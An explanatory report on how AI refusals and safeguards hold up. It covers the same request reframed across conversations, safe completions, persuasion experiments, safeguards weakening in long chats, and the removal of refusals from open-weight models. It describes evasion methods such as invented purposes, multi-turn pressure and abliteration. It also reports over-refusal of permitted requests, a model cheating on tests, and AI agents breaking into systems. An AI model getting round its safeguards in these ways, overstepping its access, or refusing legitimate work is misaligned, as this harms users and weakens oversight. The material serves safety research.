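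Researchers found that many failures came from the conversation itself. When they took conversations that a model consistently failed and put all the facts and the final question from each into one prompt, the model passed a substantial share. Reminders and summaries during the conversation helped some models, but no such measure raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6 percentage points.

The pass rates depend on the researchers' view of the right answer. People audited 100 of the scenarios and found 87 valid on all three points they checked. The conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

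Anyone who wants to measure redirection has to separate it from accidental failure. Otherwise a forgetful model would appear to be resisting harmful users when it was failing everyone. One way would be to compare forbidden goals with harmless ones of similar length and difficulty:

effect of steering = share of forbidden goals lost − share of matching harmless goals lost

If a model lost 40% of the forbidden goals and 30% of the harmless ones, only ten percentage points could be due to steering. The difference also matters to the user, because restating everything in a new conversation may fix an accidental failure, but a model trained to avoid the subject would probably steer away from it again. Neither Liscio and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared forbidden goals with harmless ones.

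### Safe completions

OpenAI has deliberately trained its models to redirect users. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which the company introduced with GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. When the researchers used two wordings to ask o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework material, it answered one request in full and refused the other.

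The new method judges the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between three responses:

1. It answers in full if the request is harmless.
2. It gives general information without usable instructions if the subject is restricted but not completely forbidden.
3. It declines politely, with a short reason and some alternatives, if it can't safely help with any part.

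Only the second response is a "safe completion" in the strict sense. If the user says they intend to cause harm, the model should decline even a general question.

During training, each answer to a safety-related request earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something useful. The table applies the formula to invented scores.

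| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full forbidden instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The formula gives low scores to both dangerous answers and useless ones. However, as the last row shows, an answer with a minor violation can outscore a fully compliant one if the extra detail makes it much more helpful. How often this happens depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

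Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison, they trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, but the researchers think those extra failures were probably less serious.

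Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scores one point on this scale and general safety advice scores two, so the score can rise by a full point without the model helping the user towards the harmful goal.

Human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

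GPT-5 Thinking also gave safe answers more often than o3, by nine percentage points on requests that could have harmless or harmful uses and by ten points on malicious ones. On biology prompts, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differed in many ways besides the training method, so the controlled comparison is better evidence that the method helped.

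Changing the stated purpose of a request is an easy workaround, but it should help less with safe completions if the model withholds the same details whatever the user claims. However, Yuan and colleagues graded individual answers and did not follow what users did next. They note that attackers often start with a general discussion and then push for specifics. A general overview could give such a user a better idea of what to ask next.

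*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach, which keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### How people react to partial help

Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to rate answers to ambiguous requests, each with an assigned motive. For example, participants asking for classic jokes might imagine collecting them for a light-hearted book or looking for ways to offend people.

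Participants preferred full help whatever motive they had been assigned. Among the alternatives, they liked vague partial help best and flat refusal least. Compared with full help, flat refusal reduced positive reactions, such as satisfaction and willingness to use the model again, more than twice as much as partial help did. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier user studies, which also found that people dislike brief denials more than informative or redirecting answers.

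A user who is less annoyed may be less likely to switch to another service, where the company can no longer monitor them. That would be an advantage over refusal, but Zheng and colleagues measured only how willing people said they were to return. Participants also saw prepared answers and could not press for more. Someone pretending to have a bad motive loses nothing when the model withholds help, so the study provides little evidence of how an actual fraudster would behave.

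### Whether conversations change what people do

Experiments on persuasion can measure behaviour more directly, although most involve people with no harmful aim. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and others did not discuss it.

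Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet those who talked to it donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, though the results are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1.

The AI hardly tried to change anyone's mind. It affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations and openly challenged them in none. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation with users, the average was £36.70. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the users, so in this experiment the users influenced the model more than it influenced them.

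An AI can be persuasive when that is its task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked with either an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, even the experts.

Some people don't notice when a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their ratings moved in the intended direction and had moved further two weeks later, but they remained unaware of the chatbot's purpose. The sample was small, and the effect did not extend to the punishments they thought appropriate.

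Persuasion can also do harm. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI.

People who give to charity or rate moral scenarios may have no strong reason to resist persuasion. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to change the behavior of 893 Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed as highly toxic. Most of the users talked with a chatbot that used one of five approaches, such as telling stories or encouraging reflection. A control group agreed to take part but had no conversation.

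About a fifth of the participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree, and some expressed remorse. But their toxic behaviour over the following month did not change significantly compared with the control group, whichever approach the chatbot used. Only 12% of the users the researchers contacted responded, and participants with a history of hostility were less likely to have a positive conversation. The people most open to persuasion may therefore have been those who least needed it. The chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models might do better.

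The closest evidence on people seeking something illegal comes from Pornhub. From March 2022, the site showed UK users a warning and a chatbot called reThink if they searched for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation* reports that searches for any of more than 28,000 banned terms triggered both. The chatbot told users that their behaviour was illegal and referred them to Stop It Now, a service that helps people stop such behaviour.

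The number of such searches fell, and one warning was enough in 82% of sessions, according to the UK charity NWG Network. Far fewer people accepted the alternative the chatbot offered. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.8 million displays of the chatbot by August 2023 and 1,656 requests for information or help, or about six per 10,000 displays. Some users saw the chatbot more than once, so the share of people who asked for help was probably higher.

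The trial suggests an interruption can stop many people from repeating a forbidden search, at least in the same session. It doesn't separate the effect of redirection from that of a plain warning. WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* reports that the chatbot appeared alongside the warning in only about half the cases. Session records also can't show whether someone gave up or went to another site. The users who continued after the first warning, in the other 18% of sessions, are the closest equivalent to determined users.

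### Whether redirection holds a determined user better than refusal

None of these studies compares how people behave after redirection with how they behave after refusal. The studies of AI models that compare redirection with refusal grade answers or ask people for their opinions, while those that measure behaviour don't make that comparison. No study has examined whether a person with a real harmful aim gives up, keeps trying or moves to another tool after an AI model redirects them.

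The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect that redirection would change a determined user's mind. Such users want the forbidden help, and a politer answer doesn't make them want it less. They can ignore an argument or a substitute as easily as a refusal. The Reddit experiment also suggests this, since even people who talked openly about their behaviour did not measurably change it.

Redirection could still delay determined users more than a refusal would. An attacker who gets a flat refusal knows immediately that a particular wording failed, but may take time to recognise that a vague answer is useless. The delay is longest when the model gives worse help without saying so, which is also the most unfair approach to honest users. Partial help risks aiding a persistent user instead, because each incomplete answer may give them something to build on.

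On this evidence, safe completions are better than flat refusal for most requests that could have good or bad purposes, because honest users get more help and people who reword a request gain less. Against a determined user, the protection probably comes from withholding details rather than from trying to change the subject.

An experiment could compare flat refusals with redirection without helping anyone do harm. Researchers could train a model to withhold a harmless piece of information and pay people to obtain it. The model would flatly refuse half the participants and redirect the other half, and everyone could use other tools. The researchers could compare how many people in each group succeeded, how long they took and where they found the answer. Payment would give participants a reason to persist, but unlike criminals, they would not fear being caught.

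## What happens when a refused user keeps talking

A user who is refused or redirected to something safer can reply with a purpose that the first message left out. An honest user may explain a real purpose and a dishonest one may invent it, but if both type the same explanation, the model receives the same text.

### Why a model can't check a reason

The hacker who broke into Mexican government systems claimed to be seeking a bug bounty, and a genuine bounty hunter would write much the same thing. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they collected real security questions for *Same Request, Different Boundary*. They treated a phrase such as "my server" only as a claim of permission, because nothing in a message can prove that the user has permission.

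A stated reason is still evidence if honest users give it more often than dishonest ones, and its effect on the odds can be calculated in the same way as that of a suspicious request. Suppose 90% of people who ask an ambiguous security question are honest, and 60% of the honest ones and 40% of the dishonest ones say they own the server. The explanation multiplies the odds that a user is honest by 1.5, which raises the probability only from 90% to 93%. If dishonest users learn that the explanation works and 60% of them start giving it, it no longer provides any evidence.

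A user's explanation can also help by changing what they need. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then says it is for a marketing course. A marketing student needs to know how brands copy a celebrity's tone, which is of limited use to a fraudster. The model can answer that narrower question without deciding whether the course exists. Safe completions take a similar approach, withholding the dangerous details whatever the user claims.

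This works only if the harmless purpose requires different information. The hospital engineer and the thief need the same exploit, so the engineer would still need verified access.

### How much help an honest user recovers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models become more useful when an honest user clarifies a request. They started with 398 requests that look harmful and gave each one a harmless purpose, based on situations that human reviewers had judged safe. Another model played the user. In some conversations it explained its purpose, asked again with the purpose included, or moved to a related question. In others it only complained, reworded the request, or made empty remarks such as "I see".

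To measure usefulness, the researchers made a checklist for each request, with an average of 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. They removed items that could enable misuse. Then

usefulness = checklist items covered by at least one answer ÷ all items on the checklist

Across the 14 models tested, the first answers covered only 10.5 to 37.6% of the checklist. When the opening message included the harmless purpose, a single answer covered 25 to 72%, so the models had left out information they could provide. When the user clarified the purpose later instead, 13 of the 14 models covered more than they had in that single answer, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell just short.

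The models also gave more harmful answers as the conversations continued. An automated judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 against a usage policy, and the researchers counted a score of 4 or more as harmful. The table ranks the models by how much safety they lost.

| Model | Usefulness, purpose stated at once | Usefulness, purpose clarified later | Harmful first answer | Any harmful answer, purpose clarified later | Rise in points |
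|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 50% | 7.9% | 12.2% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 51% | 9.3% | 20.4% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 37% | 13.9% | 31.1% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 65% | 4.3% | 22.4% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72% | 75% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25% | 53% | 5.6% | 28.9% | 23 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | 45% | 39.4% | 63.2% | 24 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 57% | 64% | 4.5% | 37.6% | 33 |
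| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 57% | 18.1% | 51.6% | 34 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49% | 61% | 8.4% | 44.7% | 36 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61% | 74% | 27.4% | 67.2% | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 66% | 24.9% | 65.8% | 41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | 71% | 7.8% | 54.2% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 75% | 9.4% | 65.0% | 56 |

The two Claude models lost the least safety, but they were also among the less useful. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 ended with similar rates of harmful answers, although GPT-5.4 had started with a lower rate and covered more of the checklist. GPT-5 mini was as useful as Qwen3-Next with fewer than half as many harmful conversations, so a model can give honest users more help without losing as much safety as Qwen3-Next did.

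Comparing conversations with single answers makes the conversations look more effective than they are, because a model that replies several times has more chances to cover the checklist and to produce a harmful answer. Harm scores rose somewhat even when the user explained nothing. But in every model, usefulness and harm both rose further when the user did explain, so the extra replies can't account for the whole change.

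The user's reply to a refusal made a large difference. When users simply explained their purpose, the answers were 16.4 percentage points more useful than the model's average. Repeating the request with the purpose included helped almost as much, but raised the harm score more than twice as much as the explanation alone. After users complained or reworded the request, answers were 7.1 points less useful than average and no safer.

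Models gave their least useful answers to empty remarks such as "I see." Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat a user who pauses to think as more suspicious than one who argues. A simpler explanation is that a user who says "I see" isn't asking for anything.

After users clarified their requests, conversations that began with a firm refusal reached about the same average harm score as those that began with a helpful answer. A company that tests only a model's first answers could therefore overestimate how well its restriction works.

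The simulated users were all designed to be honest, so the experiment never tested a liar. But a liar who typed the same explanations would get the same kinds of answer, so the share of harmful conversations roughly indicates how often an invented reason would get a harmful answer. That share could be too low, because a real attacker would choose the most effective story and push for specifics, or too high, because an answer can break a usage policy without making anyone much more able to cause harm.

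### The same request after a different conversation

Yang and colleagues held the request constant and changed what came before it. They chose 150 English-language questions that people had posted on a public security forum, and three experts agreed that 50 were benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. They put them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and sorted the responses into four outcomes:

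1. Refuse: the model gives no meaningful help with what the user asked for.
2. Bounded help: the model says something useful but withholds the operational part.
3. Comply: the model gives the help without holding back anything important.
4. Provider block: the company's system stops the request, and the model returns no answer.

The researchers put the 50 ambiguous questions to eight models, for a total of 400 question-model pairs. They asked each question directly and after each of two different prepared conversations.

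| Outcome | Asked directly | After conversation A | After conversation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 9 | 35 | 7 |
| Bounded help | 76 | 128 | 57 |
| Comply | 301 | 231 | 324 |
| Provider block | 14 | 6 | 12 |

The models fully complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after conversation A and 81.0% after conversation B. In 119 of the 400 pairs (30%), the model fully complied after one conversation but not the other. It did so only after B in 106 of them and only after A in 13. Repeated tries in a single setting also gave different results, but only about 5 to 13% of the time, and random variation would not run so strongly in one direction.

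After conversation A, the number of refusals rose by 26 and the number of bounded answers by 52, so counting only refusals would miss much of the change. A user who gets a bounded answer may not realise that the model would have given a fuller answer in another conversation.

The evidence that an earlier conversation can make a model less helpful is stronger than the evidence that it can make one more helpful. In a smaller repeat with 20 questions and five models, the models complied 93.0% of the time when asked directly, 74.3% after A and 90.0% after B. The repeat reproduced the drop after A but not the gain after B.

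A third kind of conversation also reduced compliance. On 75 of the questions, the models complied 74.2% of the time when asked directly and 57.2% after the conversation. Six of the eight models became less helpful, while two versions of GPT-5.6 became more helpful. Of the 105 responses that changed from compliance to refusal, 57 mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that still complied. Some models may therefore have based their responses on where the whole conversation seemed to be leading.

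If so, they judged it imprecisely. Compliance with high-risk questions fell from 102 of 200 pairs to 64, but compliance with benign questions also fell, from 199 to 180. Conversation A had less effect on benign questions, which models still answered in 397 of 400 cases.

The figure of 102 means models fully answered about half of the high-risk questions without any persuasion. The questions came from a public forum, where anyone can read the replies, so many of the answers may have given an attacker little extra help. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether the instructions worked. Their results are better evidence of how consistent the restriction is than of what an attacker could do with the answers.

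### When the user's reason is good but the aim is still forbidden

Clarifying a request helps users who only appeared to want something forbidden. Other users do want to break a rule and have a good reason to. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) includes the case of a journalist who wants to get around censorship under an authoritarian government. Explaining such a request honestly doesn't make it look less like rule-breaking.

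Pattison and colleagues had a model write 1,290 requests for help with evading rules. In a control group, the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse. In the others, one of four things undermined the rule:

- The authority had no right to impose it.
- Its content was unjust or absurd.
- The authority applied it unfairly, for example retroactively.
- The user had a strong reason for an exception.

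The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, ranging from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule. The researchers then collected answers from 18 model configurations across seven model families, and another model judged whether each answer gave practical help with evading the rule.

The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests to evade a bad rule. They declined almost all requests to evade a fair one, helping with only 4.2%, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. Many of the requests involved knowledge that could be dangerous for other reasons, such as how to get past a security system. The models still declined 59.6% of the requests in which an automated check found no such danger.

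The models often discussed the user's reason and then declined anyway. The judge found that they considered whether the rule should be obeyed in 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule. Human reviewers thought the judge gave credit for this too easily, so the true share is probably lower.

Grok 4 was the most permissive model, but not the best at distinguishing bad rules from fair ones. It helped with 58% of requests to evade bad rules and 33.5% of requests to evade fair ones. GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions helped with only about 8 to 11% of requests to evade bad rules.

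The researchers call the refusals a failure of moral reasoning, which is too harsh for some of them. The count includes answers that sent the user to a lawyer or a complaints procedure, which may be better advice than evading the rule. The judge also classified about 70% of the unhelpful answers as citing a harm separate from the rule, such as physical danger, although Pattison and colleagues suspect that figure is too high. Finally, the researchers stipulated the facts of each case. In real use, a model has only the tenant's account of the landlord, and a tenant who is in the wrong can tell an equally sympathetic story.

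For people who really face an unjust rule, the result is still discouraging. They had already given their reasons in the first message, so they had little left to clarify. The study didn't test follow-up messages, but the answers suggest that the obstacle was often the user's aim rather than a misunderstanding. Such a user could switch to a more permissive model or ask a person. They could also invent a harmless purpose, and if that works better than the truth, the restriction favours people who are willing to lie.

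### When safeguards weaken in long conversations

A restriction on self-harm content protects the person asking. If that person keeps talking and the model then provides the content, they are the one at risk.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A model might respond correctly when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. The company referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises but did not name them.

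On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company could have detected and stopped his conversations with ChatGPT but did not, even though it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports.

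The number of referrals doesn't show whether the safeguards failed, because a system can respond correctly 100 times and still give a dangerous answer another time. But the number does suggest that repeating the same referral is a weak response when someone stays in distress.

Long conversations are risky even if a model's reliability never changes, because every answer is another chance to fail. OpenAI described a worse problem, in which the failure rate itself rises as the conversation continues. Liscio and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their experiments, where a written instruction had lost most of its effect by the second answer. A test that uses only single messages would miss both problems.

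OpenAI later updated GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI measured a rise from 77% to 91% in the share of suicide-related responses that met its standards, and found the model more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, an older model that features in many of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT.

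OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a separate model that now writes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It also trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of what the user wrote earlier.

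OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting levels, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. These tests must have been harder than the earlier ones, since a score of 91% can't rise by 50%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT overcautious in a later conversation. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in what users preferred in ordinary chats.

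The company is considering similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The notes would have the same weaknesses there as any monitor that follows a user over time. For example, attackers could spread their requests across accounts.

The courts have not decided whether OpenAI is responsible. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated 13 lawsuits, including the Raine family's. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reports that the families were still pursuing their claims in December. Eight states have also sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

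In one of the newer lawsuits against OpenAI, a family argues that ChatGPT needed a limit on advice about prescription drugs that users could not talk it out of. The family points out that OpenAI's published rules forbid the model to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user says, but give less authority to its guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the report appeared.

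### What persistence gains each kind of user

Honest users with a harmless purpose gain the most from continuing after a refusal. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying the purpose raised usefulness by 24 to 51 percentage points over the first answer. On most models, including the purpose in the first message worked nearly as well. Explaining also works better than complaining, although a person who feels wrongly accused may not think to explain.

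An honest user who wants to break an unjust rule probably gains much less from continuing to talk, since the models often understood the reason and declined anyway. The hospital engineer probably also gains much less, because the classifiers can't check the engineer's explanation.

A dishonest user can get whatever the model would give an honest person who told the same story. In tests, the models that gave in most often produced a harmful answer in about two-thirds of conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about one in eight. Those tests covered a broad range of misconduct, so they don't show that a story would get anyone past the special classifiers for weapons. A user who keeps arguing also leaves more evidence for the company to find. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If the company notices, then, the thief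 risks more by arguing than the marketing student does.

A person in crisis who keeps talking may get a worse answer than they got at first. A model should become more careful with that person as signs of danger accumulate, but less careful with the marketing student after one sentence of explanation. A company can't meet both needs with a single rule about how easily a model reverses a refusal. It has to let users argue against refusals on ambiguous subjects and keep the model refusing on the few where an answer could lead to a death, even though some honest people will explain themselves on those subjects and still be refused.

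## Open-weight models, from which refusals can be removed

A user who can't persuade a model to comply can use another. How much the refusal hinders that user depends on the best alternative available. Rival companies can tighten the restrictions on their own models, but nobody can tighten those on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### What changes after a download

A downloaded model runs without the company's classifiers or account bans. The only safeguard that comes with it is its refusal training, which is stored in parameters the user can change.

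Undoing that training once took expertise. By May 2026 it took very little effort, according to a New York Times report republished by The Star as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the Times that it had been very complicated a year earlier. Davies also says that companies have made much less progress against attackers who hold the weights than against those who use a hosted model.

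Removing refusals works imperfectly and can have side effects. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small sample of models answered 12.5% of harmful requests without a refusal before the alteration and 68% after it. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that altered versions of two model families made optimistic bets 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. This side effect hardly matters to someone who wants a phishing email, though it does to someone who relies on the model for sound decisions.

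The strongest open models may not need to be altered to help with hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The security company Irregular got no refusals from the newer GLM-5.3 either, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

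A model's size can be a bigger obstacle than its refusals. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill about 377 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. A determined user can rent larger machines or wait for a smaller model to match it. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

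### Who has moved to open models

According to the displacement argument, people will switch to open models when hosted ones refuse their requests. So far, researchers have much better counts of altered models than of the people who use them.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), eight researchers at 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and GitHub, a site for sharing code. They covered January 2024 to early March 2026. Lin and colleagues had earlier searched Hugging Face and looked at three underground forums.

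| What the researchers counted | Number | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Altered models on Hugging Face | 3,471 | How many people use them |
| Compressed copies of those models | 8,164 | Whether anyone new downloads them |
| Applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models | 1,643 | How many people run them, and why |
| Listings about such models on three underground forums | 32 | Whether the buyers had tried a hosted model |

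Producers published about 89 altered models per month until November 2025, when a tool automated the removal of refusals, and about 338 per month afterwards. The number of new applications had already started to rise in mid-2025, when altered models became easier to install. 10a Labs infers that ease of use matters more than the number of models, which fits the evidence from earlier bans.

Removing the models from Hugging Face would be difficult. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The site no longer hosts the profile or models of one of those accounts, but copies remain under other accounts and on other sites.

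The 10a Labs researchers used GPT-5 to classify the applications and labelled a quarter of them explicitly malicious, but did not check the classifications against human judgement. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or seven each on average, so most had probably attracted little interest.

Published download totals exaggerate displacement. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. Ten models account for 85 million of those downloads, and at least seven of the ten are original releases that people may have downloaded for ordinary purposes. Automated systems can also download the same model repeatedly.

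Developers described 3,446 of the models as suitable for erotic role-play or similar uses and 413 as suitable for offensive hacking. Like Pornhub's viewers, people who want erotic stories are a large group with an easy substitute, so the number who have switched to these models is little evidence of how many criminals have.

Reports of attacks add only a few cases. In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An agent is software that directs a model through a series of actions. Open-source agents can also direct closed models, so the description doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight one. Axios also doesn't report that a hosted model had refused them. On the underground forums, experienced users taught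 others to build replacements for commercial criminal chatbots, so the move there was from one criminal tool to another. The consultant in Mali did move from a hosted model to local ones, but he had already got the help he needed from Claude.

In the clearest case of a refused user turning to an open model, the user was the victim of an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading US models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

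It is well established that users can switch to open-weight models altered to remove refusals when a hosted model turns them down. Claims about how many do so are still assertions, because nobody has published anything like the browsing records that showed where Pornhub's viewers went. Researchers could compare downloads of altered models before and after a company tightens the restrictions on a popular hosted model, although this would miss people who had already downloaded one.

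### How far behind open models are

A user who moves to an open model usually gets a weaker one. Researchers express the difference as a time:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model that did as well

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. This comparison is rough, since Epoch gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6's score.

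The table gives average or typical lags. The July figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the others from Epoch.

| Published | What the testers compared | Lag of the leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | 70 separate hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
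| July 2026 | Simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute treats the result as weaker evidence than the results from separate tasks, because it has fewer simulations than tasks. The simulated network also has no defenders. But the longer lag is plausible, since a model that can do each step may still lose track of what it is doing over a long attack.

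According to the institute, the lag on hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed. Epoch's October figure of 6 to 7 months doesn't show that it has widened again, because Epoch used a different test. The estimates might also be too low. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't practise on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's general index, the lag it measures would be nearly eight months instead of four. The post adds that private tests often run open models through outside providers, whose service may make the models look worse than they are.

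An average lag also hides sudden jumps. In a joint test by the UK institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program on any of 41 browser flaws, while the leading US models did so on 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have been trained on few examples of advanced hacking. A US official had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, using Claude Fable 5. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so if the accusation is true, answers to them would have been largely missing from the training data.

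If this is right, Anthropic's restriction slowed a competitor as well as individual users. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have just worked less on hacking. Z.ai improved in another way, by having GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws in controlled environments. Within weeks of the Kimi test, it released a model that could write complete exploits for flaws in the same browser.

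### What the delay buys

A determined user will take whichever route is quickest. Let *J* be the time this user would need to find or buy a jailbreak for the new closed model, *L* the time until an open model can do the same task, and *S* the time needed to set that open model up. Then

delay = the smaller of *J* and (*L* + *S*)

If a skilled team can jailbreak the closed model in a day, the restriction delays them by a day, whatever open models can do. Someone who would never find a jailbreak is delayed by *L* + *S*. On the 2026 estimates, that is about four to seven months, plus the set-up time, for a hacking task at the edge of what closed models can do. If an open model can already do the task, *L* is zero and the restriction delays the user only by the set-up time. This is probably true of crude phishing emails.

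The calculation assumes that developers keep releasing strong open models. If they stopped, a user without a jailbreak could wait indefinitely for a new dangerous ability. If they continue and the lag stays constant, each dangerous ability still becomes available to such a user, but several months after vetted defenders get it through the newest closed models.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic then compared the two models on the same browser flaws. GLM-5.3 wrote a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that the model could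 still do most of its normal tasks.

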